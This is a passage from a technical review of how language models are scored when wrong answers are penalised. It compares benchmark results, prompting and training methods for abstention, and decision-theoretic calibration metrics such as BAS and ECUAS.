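However, the win at L = 0 comes from a different procedure. Abstaining is not allowed at t = 0, so the system picks the better of the two responses instead of checking whether they agree. The second column also shows that a hidden penalty of 1 is enough to favor the check for all four models. The penalty rewards abstaining, and stating it lets a system abstain when errors are heavily penalized and guess when they are unpenalized, so a developer no longer has to give up accuracy to reduce errors.

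At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models score below zero without the check, even though the questions include the rule. A system that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Of the answers the models gave, fewer than 75% were correct at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

The closed-rubric scores at these penalties can be calculated from the table, because the experiment rescored the same answers. At L = 3 they are about −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.8 for GPT-5 and −0.9 for Grok 4. The check raises Gemini 3 Pro to about 0.3 and GPT-5 to about 0, and leaves the other two negative. At L = 9 all four stay negative even with the check. SimpleQA deliberately uses questions that models tend to get wrong, so the same models could be well worth using on easier questions at these penalties.

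### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a public leaderboard that deducts one point for each wrong answer. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company has published only a tenth of the questions, to keep the rest out of training data.

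The leaderboard's main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − w),

where c and w are the shares of questions answered correctly and wrongly. Partially correct answers count as 0. The index is 100 times U_t at t = 0.5. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and was best in law and software engineering, but GPT-5.1 was best in business and Grok 4 in health. Newer models have since replaced these, and Artificial Analysis updates the standings on its website, so the first results are now mainly useful for seeing how the metric behaves.

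Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Combining this rate with accuracy gives w, and then the utility at any penalty. The figures below use this method, except that the wrong answers for Claude 4.1 Opus come from its index.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | U_t at L = 0.5 | U_t at L = 1 | U_t at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
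| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 0.14 | −0.10 | −1.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for first on accuracy alone. Claude 4.1 Opus leads when the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 1. When L is above about 2, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku scores higher than Opus because it makes fewer errors, even though it gives less than half as many correct answers. At those penalties all four models do worse than abstaining, so a user would have no reason to pick any of them for these questions.

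A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth out of 36, so for a user who needs an answer to be at least 50% likely to be right, most of these models did more harm than good on this question set. Jackson and colleagues call the abstaining model's high rank a limitation of the index and suggest lowering the penalty to 0.5 in a later version. That penalty would suit users who accept a one-in-three chance that an answer is right. The change is justified only if such users exist, not because it would raise models' scores.

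### A penalty-aware test of retrieval products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a 2026 test of retrieval products, which look up documents before answering, sets L = 4. It covers products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, along with GPT-5.4 working without documents. The researchers gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 checked SimpleQA questions, and asked every question three times. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without information about which product had produced each one, and all three gave the same grade to 98.9% of the answers.

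For 18 questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. The paper calls them canaries and counts any answer to them as an error, even a factually correct one, because the product must have relied on the model's memory. Google's product answered canaries 98% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%.

The last three columns below are recalculated from the published counts, treating correct answers to canaries as correct.

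| Product | Accuracy | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 | L = 1, recounted | L = 4, recounted | L = 9, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 0.929 | 0.872 | 0.777 |
| Google | 0.968 | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 | 0.938 | 0.848 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.844 | 0.777 | 0.665 |

Access to documents made by far the largest difference. Without it, GPT-5.4 answered 29% of the questions correctly and scored −1.93 at L = 4. The three products were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they chose to answer, so even at L = 9 they all scored higher than they would have by abstaining on every question.

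Google's product has the highest accuracy, but in the published scores OpenAI's leads at every penalty L tested from 1 to 9. The paper concludes that its findings do not depend on the choice of L = 4, but they do depend on how it treats the canaries. In the recount, Google's product leads at L = 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai's until L is about 13. In the published scores, CustomGPT.ai's product has overtaken Google's by L = 9.

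Whether a correct answer from the model's memory should count as an error depends on the buyer. A law firm that needs every statement to come from its own files might count it as one, but a help desk loses nothing if the customer got the right answer. The paper hypothesizes that the model's memory would rarely hold the right answer to questions about private documents, so a product that always answers would often make one up. It tested only public facts.

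At L = 4, the gap between Google's product and CustomGPT.ai's is within sampling error, and the gap between OpenAI's and Google's narrowly misses the paper's corrected significance threshold. The authors disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, and they released the logs. Their product came last of the three at L = 4.

### Hidden rules and default behaviour

AA-Omniscience and the retrieval test don't tell models the penalty, so their scores combine what a model knows with how readily it abstains by default. A rerun in *Nature* of the two small OpenAI models separates these two factors. On plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% vs. 16.0%) because GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of them. When the questions told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% vs. 20.2%). Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy likewise rose from 37% to 46% when it had to guess,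 reducing GPT-5's lead over it from 12 points to 4.

Default behaviour still matters to people who use a chatbot without customising it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use, since users rarely state a confidence threshold. A company that writes its own instructions can state a threshold, and needs to know how well the model will follow it.

Even the default is hard to isolate. In the retrieval test, the products from OpenAI and Google received an instruction that included wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did not, because its platform doesn't accept such a message with each request. It still abstained most often, on 11% of questions compared with 3% and 0.2% for the other two. Most of its abstentions came when its search returned no sources, so the 11% partly reflects how the company built the product.

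The *Nature* experiment shows which method an open rubric would favor, but it did not involve training a model on questions that include one. A model trained that way could learn to respond to the rubric's wording and still guess in ordinary conversations. Testing it on questions without a rubric would show whether it does.

### Who sets the penalty

OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, so any positive L is consistent with that order. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift.

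Stating the penalty makes the grading fair to the model even if the penalty is arbitrary, but that penalty may not suit a particular user. Reporting results under several penalties, as the *Nature* experiment and the retrieval test do, lets readers use the one that best matches how much a wrong answer would harm them. Producing a single ranking for a leaderboard still requires choosing one penalty or deciding how to weight several.

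Low penalties can also make a result hard to interpret. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and offers 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a deduction of 0.5, 1 or 2 for an error. These penalties correspond to L values of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and t values of 0.11, 0.2 and 0.33. One version of the instructions does not warn that every option may be wrong. At the lowest penalty, a model that gives one option a 15% chance of being right should choose it, so answering would not show poor judgement.

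High penalties magnify the effect of errors in a benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Suppose each error made the grader mark a right answer wrong. A model that always answered correctly would then score 0.94 at L = 0, 0.74 at L = 3 and 0.35 at L = 9. At L = 99 it would score about −5.5, far less than a model that never answered. A benchmark cannot sensibly use a threshold of 0.99 unless well over 99% of its grades are correct.

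### Adoption

Leading laboratories and leaderboards have adopted parts of the idea. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" of correct minus incorrect answers, which Kalai and colleagues consider better than accuracy but not right for every use. Artificial Analysis applies the same penalty in its index. Google, however, used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3 in 2025, although the test was designed to reward models for declining to answer when they should.

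These penalties are fixed, and the questions in AA-Omniscience don't include the penalty. The main proposal is to create open-rubric versions of the benchmarks that developers already compete on, which would be a larger change. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examined four current benchmarks and found that none gave credit for abstaining. It adds that developers also train models on some benchmarks. A model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gets no reward for declining to answer, and the paper argues that the resulting habit of answering carries over to tasks where declining would be correct.

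## Whether models answer less when errors are said to cost more

A company that knows its error penalty L could write it into the prompt and let the model decide which questions to answer. For this to work, the model has to estimate the chance that its answer is correct, convert L into a threshold t, and abstain when the estimate falls below t. Many models abstain when a prompt gives them the option, but far fewer abstain more often as the penalty rises.

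### Policy consistency and regret

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduces a test called RiskEval. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model follows Chow's rule for its own stated confidence s, answering when s ≥ t and abstaining when s < t. Regret is the expected score that the model gives up, judged by its own s. Answering has an expected score of

s − L(1 − s) = (1 + L)(s − t),

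and abstaining scores 0. The wrong choice therefore costs (1 + L)|s − t|, and the right one costs nothing. Dividing by 1 + L gives the normalized regret, |s − t|, which doesn't grow merely because the penalty did. RiskEval normalizes utility in the same way, which gives (1 − t)U_t, the gain over abstaining on the reward scale.

Suppose a model answers at L = 9 with a stated confidence of 0.8. The threshold is 0.9, so it should have abstained, and its regret is 1 point, or 0.1 after normalizing. If it had stated 0.95, its choice would have been consistent and its regret zero, even if such answers are right only half the time. Consistency and regret only measure whether a model acts on its stated confidence, so measuring whether the user gains requires utility, which depends on the actual grades.

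### RiskEval's results

RiskEval covers ten models, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The prompt contains the payoffs and an instruction to give either an answer or the word ABSTAIN, plus a numeric confidence. It doesn't include the threshold t, so the model has to work that out itself. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GSM8K, with 128 from each, and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

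The table shows results for six of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where t is at least 0.91. The last column shows the results when an external threshold on the model's stated confidence replaces the model's own choice of whether to answer.

| Model | Mean confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized utility, own choice | Normalized utility, external threshold |
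|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Always abstain | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

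The external threshold improves utility for all ten models, and GPT-5-nano gains the most. But every model's utility is still negative, so all ten do worse than a system that always abstains, which would score zero. GPT-5-nano's average confidence is far below the 0.91 threshold, so its gain probably comes mostly from withholding nearly all its answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the highest policy consistency but the worst utility under the external threshold, because many of its wrong answers have high enough confidence to pass.

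The external threshold also helps on GPQA Diamond, where nine of the ten models average above zero. That average covers all penalties, including low ones at which answering is usually worthwhile anyway.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as it should, because a penalty doesn't alter the chance that an answer is right. The models' decisions about whether to answer hardly changed either, even when a different prompt told them to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low.

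Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found the same pattern in 11 frontier models in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told the models that the penalty for a wrong answer, L, was 1, 5, 25 or 100, and tested them on GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam questions in MedQA. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 10% error rate, answering every question breaks even at L = 9 and gives an average utility of about −9 per question at L = 100.

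### High abstention without threshold-following

A model may abstain often whatever the penalty is. Moon tested for this on 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four fully open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used the wording of the *Nature* experiment.

At t = 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only the answer or with "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the checkpoints answered slightly more often under the stricter rule. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

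An evaluator who tested only t = 0.75 with the extra line could easily mistake the 91% abstention rate for obedience to a strict rule. Abstention was already 93% at t = 0.5, which left little room for it to rise. But it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models, which had more room because they abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line.

Moon also checked individual questions for monotonicity. If a model's belief about an answer doesn't depend on t, it must decline at t = 0.9 any question it declines at t = 0.5. This holds however badly calibrated the belief is, so the check needs neither a confidence score nor the correct answer. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one broke it on 40%. Some reversals could be noise, and the stated threshold might itself change what a model believes.

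With the line, reversals were rare because the checkpoints declined almost everything. The final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5. When told never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. A model that gave each of these answers less than a 50% chance of being right would be following the rule, but it would be too pessimistic about many of them.

Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold at all by supplying the missing probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. Under that rule, a model told that its answer has a 70% chance of being correct should answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9. At 40% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both.

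The probe measures how much more likely the model is to give the answer at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9. It takes this difference for probabilities where the right choice changes between the two values of t, then subtracts the same difference for probabilities where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores t scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually around the right thresholds would also score well below 1, but Moon's example of such a model still scores 0.22.

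The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and the answer. Part of the difficulty is that the Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability. But the OLMo 3 checkpoints relied mostly on the stated probability and still responded weakly to t.

### Why some frontier models do respond

The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as t rose, and so did GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Moon gave four of the open checkpoints the *Nature* prompts on a checked version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75, so differences between the models explain part of why the results differ.

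Wording probably explains another part, since commercial models in RiskEval hardly reacted. RiskEval gives only the payoffs, while the *Nature* prompt also includes the probability below which to abstain. The GPT-4o prompt goes further by telling the model to choose an answer, privately rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100, compare the rating with the threshold, and then either answer or ask an "oracle" for help. The model doesn't have to work out the threshold from the payoffs, and abstaining is presented as asking for advice.

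*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested four-option questions with penalties of L = 8, 4, 0.25 and 0.125. At the two lower penalties, a blind guess scores higher on average than refusing. According to Moon's summary, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but they departed from the best policy. They chose better when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. These studies differ in models, questions and wording, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes.

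Abstaining more as the instructed threshold t rises is also weak compliance. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. According to a curve fitted to its choices, it was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%.

With the GPT-4o prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's responsiveness to the threshold therefore depends on a prompt chosen to produce it.

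Size alone doesn't make models follow the threshold, at least up to 32 billion parameters. With Moon's extra line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points in eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B did much better in the probe, at 0.46, but its abstention still rose by only 3.4 points. It could compare a supplied probability with a threshold but didn't do this for its own answers. OLMo 2 32B had a utility of +0.33 at t = 0.75 while abstaining at nearly the same rate at every threshold, so a good utility doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold either.

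Small changes in wording affected abstention more than changes in t did. Without the extra line, the 12 checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions at t = 0.75 when the rule deducted points for errors. They abstained on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of that rule, and on 55% when the prompt had a line allowing "I don't know" but no threshold.

### Penalizing errors or rewarding abstention

A prompt can also discourage guessing by paying for abstentions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied both payoffs for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. With a reward for abstaining, answering pays when the probability of being correct is at least

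(error penalty + abstention reward) / (correct-answer reward + error penalty).

This formula gives the implied thresholds in the table. "Errors caught" is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model avoided by abstaining. Zong and colleagues measured this by asking the model for its best guess after every abstention.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Error rate among answers given | Errors caught |
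|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 42% | 48% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 45% | 40% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 43% | 47% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | always abstain | 29% | 78% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect, though it should have suppressed nearly every answer. When the reward for abstaining was multiplied by 100 instead, the effect was large, but the model still answered too often. It answered 68% of the questions it would have got right, even though abstaining earned 40 points and no answer could earn more than 1.

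Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining affects abstention most. This seems to conflict with Moon's experiment, where t is that reward and changing it had little effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That fits the results for ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, but raising the reward to 40 points shows that an extreme amount can matter too.

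Zong and colleagues' full method adds a request for a stated confidence and principles such as being responsible for one's words. Without the confidence request, GPT-5 mini abstained too often, and its coverage fell from 56% to 25%. The full method lowered error rates compared with unprompted answering, but not by enough. Under the stated payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right. The answers given were right 65% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 68% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 49% for Llama-3-8B, so all three models would have scored higher by always abstaining.

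### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Models that ignore the penalty might still use their confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it processes a question. To find the pattern, the researchers took questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where it barely did. They averaged the model's activations over each group and used the difference between the two averages.

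Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of 500 other questions. Subtracting the pattern at full strength raised this to 66.5%, and adding it lowered it to 7.0%. When Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59% to 54%.

The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. This split is less informative than it looks because the model picks whichever option has the highest probability, and "abstain" is one of the options. Measuring how far probability moves away from "abstain" is therefore close to measuring the decision itself. The pattern also came from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may reflect a general tendency to answer as well as confidence.

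Other evidence doesn't depend on steering. In all four models analysed, confidence measured before the prompt offered an option to abstain predicted which questions the model would later decline. Stated confidence and token probabilities each added information that the other lacked. RiskEval uses only stated confidence, so some of the inconsistency it finds may arise because a different internal signal drives the decision to answer or abstain. This could account for low policy consistency, but negative utility would still be a failure.

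These findings are compatible with the flat results above if a model compares its confidence with its own threshold and the stated penalty barely changes that threshold.

### Training the threshold into the model

Training can change that built-in threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They scored answers with the same payoffs as in U_t and trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different penalty, on MATH, a set of competition problems.

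The copy trained at L = 0 almost never abstained and got 11.4% of problems wrong. The copy trained at L = 10 abstained on 34% and got 2.75% wrong. At a penalty of 10, the first has a utility of about −0.25 and the second about +0.35, so a user with that penalty should avoid the first and would gain from the second. However, the method can make a model abstain too often. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained at L = 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

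A single model given the penalty in its prompt would be more practical, but it worked much less well. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points over the same range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

Terven and colleagues give a reason why a model might fail to learn from a varying threshold, t. Their training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. A correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If every response is an answer, t lowers all the scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. The model therefore learns how heavily errors are penalized only when some of the responses are abstentions.

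Qwen3-14B was trained with prompts that stated a threshold of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9 and a reward that used the same threshold. After this training, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 points. In a control run, the prompts varied in the same way but the reward always used a threshold of 0.75, and coverage fell by 2.2 points. There was therefore no sign that making the reward follow the stated threshold made the model more responsive to it.

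Moon instead fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to its recalibrated P(True), using examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But asking either version for a reply of a few words made it answer about 93% of questions at t = 0.75, so abstention still depended on the prompt's wording.

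The next table uses the scale of (1 − t)U_t to compare the trained models with a threshold on the original model's calibrated P(True). The OLMo 3 results are for the version trained at four thresholds, which did not include 0.6 or 0.75.

| Model and questions | t | Trained decision | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | average of 0.65 and 0.85 | +0.009 | +0.024 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-Open | average of 0.65 and 0.85 | −0.023 | −0.031 |
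| OLMo 3 7B, TriviaQA and PopQA | 0.6 | +0.019 | +0.032 |
| OLMo 3 7B, TriviaQA and PopQA | 0.75 | 0.000 | +0.009 |

The external threshold does better in three of the four rows, but the gaps are small and Terven and colleagues' results varied considerably between training runs. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where Moon's method raised U_t from −0.054 to +0.088 at a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training. That result comes from one training run and 500 questions.

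### When an external threshold is the better choice

Two systems can be hard to compare when one answers far more questions than the other. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the external threshold until both systems answer the same share of questions. They then ask whether abstention training lowers the error rate by improving the answers or by withholding the wrong ones.

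Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards abstention, on three models and three question sets. On average, the original model was wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. A threshold on the original model's semantic entropy did about equally well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's lower error rate came from giving better answers. They then trained the models only for accuracy and used a threshold on a trained probe to decide which questions to decline. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the probe method's error rate averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons.

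They also retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error, these rewards imply thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings. Mohamadi and colleagues' separate copies differed far more, partly because their penalties covered a wider range, but their abstention rate on MATH rose by only about 6 points between L = 0 and L = 1.

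Models sometimes choose which questions to answer better than an external threshold does. At equal coverage, Llama-3-8B had an error rate of 52% with Zong and colleagues' prompt and 57% with a threshold on its stated confidence. GPT-5 mini did better with the threshold (32%) than with the prompt (36%). Mohamadi and colleagues report that their models trained for a single penalty beat a threshold on the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, especially at high penalties. A company with one stable penalty and answers that are easy to grade might therefore prefer to train for that penalty. If the penalty varies between customers, the company can adjust an external threshold without retraining the model.

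Moon's external threshold needs labelled answers for calibration. For OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 labelled answers and better when calibrated on 200. When it was calibrated on labels from the test questions themselves, the 12 checkpoints answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the prompt that included the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. Reward was 0.067 higher with the external threshold than with that prompt at t = 0.5, but only 0.004 higher at 0.75, which is within sampling error.

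The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones users ask. In the test described earlier, with the threshold set on TriviaQA, Moon's system still answered 29% of PopQA questions at t = 0.75, although many of them concern obscure subjects, and it scored 0.071 below the prompt with the extra line. A threshold set on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, but it still beat the prompt by 0.104 at t = 0.5. A company unsure what its customers will ask would do better to calibrate on questions that are too hard than on ones that are too easy.

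## The BAS and ECUAS metrics for deciding whether to answer

Using an external threshold requires a confidence s close to the true probability of being correct. The utility U_t measures how well a confidence serves users with one threshold t. Two metrics published in spring 2026, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) and the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems (ECUAS), average over all thresholds instead. ECUAS is a family of metrics. For questions with many possible answers, one member equals 1 minus BAS, and another equals the Brier score plus the error rate.

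### BAS as an average of utilities

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, assume that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each user accepts an answer when s is at least t. A correct answer earns 1 point from every user with a threshold up to s and nothing from the others. Its average is

∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s.

A wrong answer costs each user who accepts it L = t/(1 − t), so its average is

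−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

BAS is the mean of these values over all questions, which equals the average of U_t over all t. A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that is always right and fully certain scores 1. BAS has no lower limit. A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at a confidence of 0.5, 1.40 at 0.9 and 3.62 at 0.99.

If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The derivative, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero only at s = p, so the expected score is highest when the reported confidence equals the true probability. Overstating the probability lowers the expected score more than understating it by the same amount. When p is 0.9, a confidence of 0.99 lowers the expected score by 0.140, while a confidence of 0.81 lowers it by only 0.026. Both add 0.0081 to the expected Brier score.

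In the ten-answer example, the graded and two-level scores have almost the same Brier score, but their BAS values are 0.30 and 0.36. The graded score has the lower BAS because of its wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9, even though it is at least as good for every user with a threshold below 2/3.

### ECUAS as an average of costs

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) uses costs instead of points. A correct answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and rejecting an answer costs γ, which is between 0 and 1. If the confidence s is accurate, accepting an answer has an expected cost of 1 − s, so a user should accept when s is at least the threshold t = 1 − γ. Cautious users are those with a low γ.

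ECUAS_n averages this cost over all γ with a weight proportional to γ^(n − 1), where the evaluator chooses n. When a question has very many possible answers, the full weight is (n + 1)γ^(n − 1). At any one threshold the average cost per question is (1 − t)(1 − U_t). Multiplying by the weight and integrating gives

ECUAS_n = 1 − ∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − t)ⁿ U_t dt.

For n = 0 the weight on U_t is 1 everywhere, so ECUAS_0 = 1 − BAS. The same result follows from the costs of single answers, which are 1 − s for a correct answer and 1 − s − ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

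For n = 1 a correct answer costs (1 − s)² and a wrong one costs 1 + s². These are the two values of the Brier score, with an extra point for each error, so

ECUAS_1 = Brier score + error rate.

The published results on TriviaQA confirm this. With confidence taken from token probabilities, the open model Qwen3.5 9B has a Brier score of 0.132 and an error rate of 0.251. These add up to 0.383, and the published ECUAS_1 is 0.382. The sum is within 0.001 of the published ECUAS_1 for all 21 combinations of model and confidence method.

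As n grows, ECUAS_n gives more weight to users who accept almost any answer, and it approaches the error rate. The identities are not exact for multiple-choice questions, because Estienne and colleagues leave out thresholds below 1/K, where K is the number of options. The most likely option always has a probability of at least 1/K, so every answer would pass those thresholds. They say the difference is negligible once K exceeds about 16.

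### The claim about the Brier score and log loss

A table in *BAS* compares six metrics, including the Brier score and log loss, and lists only BAS as having a "decision-theoretic derivation". This is wrong about the Brier score and log loss. Schervish's 1989 result implies that each is an average of decision costs over thresholds, and Moon points out that U_t is the building block of such averages. The Brier score also follows from the payoffs that BAS uses. Averaging U_t with the weight 2(1 − t) gives accuracy minus the Brier score, and an appendix to *BAS* allows any positive weight.

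Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had derived that result four months earlier in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, which *BAS* cites. They started with the same payoffs and rescaled them so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. Averaging these payoffs uniformly over t gave a reward equal to correctness minus the squared error of the confidence.

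Both groups assume the same users making the same decisions, and their metrics differ only because they measure payoffs in different units. In U_t, only the penalty for an error varies between users. With the rescaled payoffs, the difference between a correct and a wrong answer is the same for everybody, and cautious users gain less from a correct answer relative to abstaining. U_t seems to describe a pharmacy helpline better, since a correct answer there is about as useful as elsewhere but a wrong one does more harm. This is a good argument for the weights in BAS, but the Brier score is still just as much a measure of decisions.

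Log loss can be written as an average of decision costs, which measure the shortfall from perfect decisions. It can't be written as an average of the utilities U_t, because that would require the weight 1/t, whose total is infinite near t = 0.

*BAS* correctly claims that its metric treats overconfidence differently from log loss and the Brier score, which weight the decision costs at t and 1 − t equally. In one of its examples, a cautious model gives its two correct answers confidences of 0.90 and 0.01 and its two wrong answers 0.10 each. An overconfident model gives both correct answers 0.90 and the wrong ones 0.10 and 0.99. Both models have a log loss of 1.23 and a Brier score of 0.25, but BAS is 0.22 for the cautious model and −0.46 for the overconfident one. In the paper's experiments, however, BAS and log loss were highly correlated, because current models are far more often overconfident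 than underconfident.

### BAS results for twelve models

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested twelve models on SimpleQA, on MedQA's medical exam questions and on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model gave its answer and its confidence in the same reply. GPT-4o graded the SimpleQA answers and agreed with human graders on all 200 answers that the humans checked.

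The table shows six of the models. The figure in brackets is the BAS that a model would get by stating its overall accuracy, A, as the confidence of every answer:

A + (1 − A) ln(1 − A).

Each user then follows the better of the two policies that need no score, always answering or always abstaining.

| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.48 (0.05) | 0.76 (0.72) | 0.45 (0.30) |
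| GPT-oss-120b | −0.66 (0.01) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.57 (0.40) |
| Grok-3 | −0.90 (0.06) | 0.73 (0.69) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Mistral Medium | −1.26 (0.02) | 0.57 (0.56) | −1.42 (0.05) |
| GPT-4o | −1.30 (0.02) | 0.70 (0.70) | −5.06 (0.01) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 (0.02) | 0.57 (0.55) | −3.81 (0.00) |

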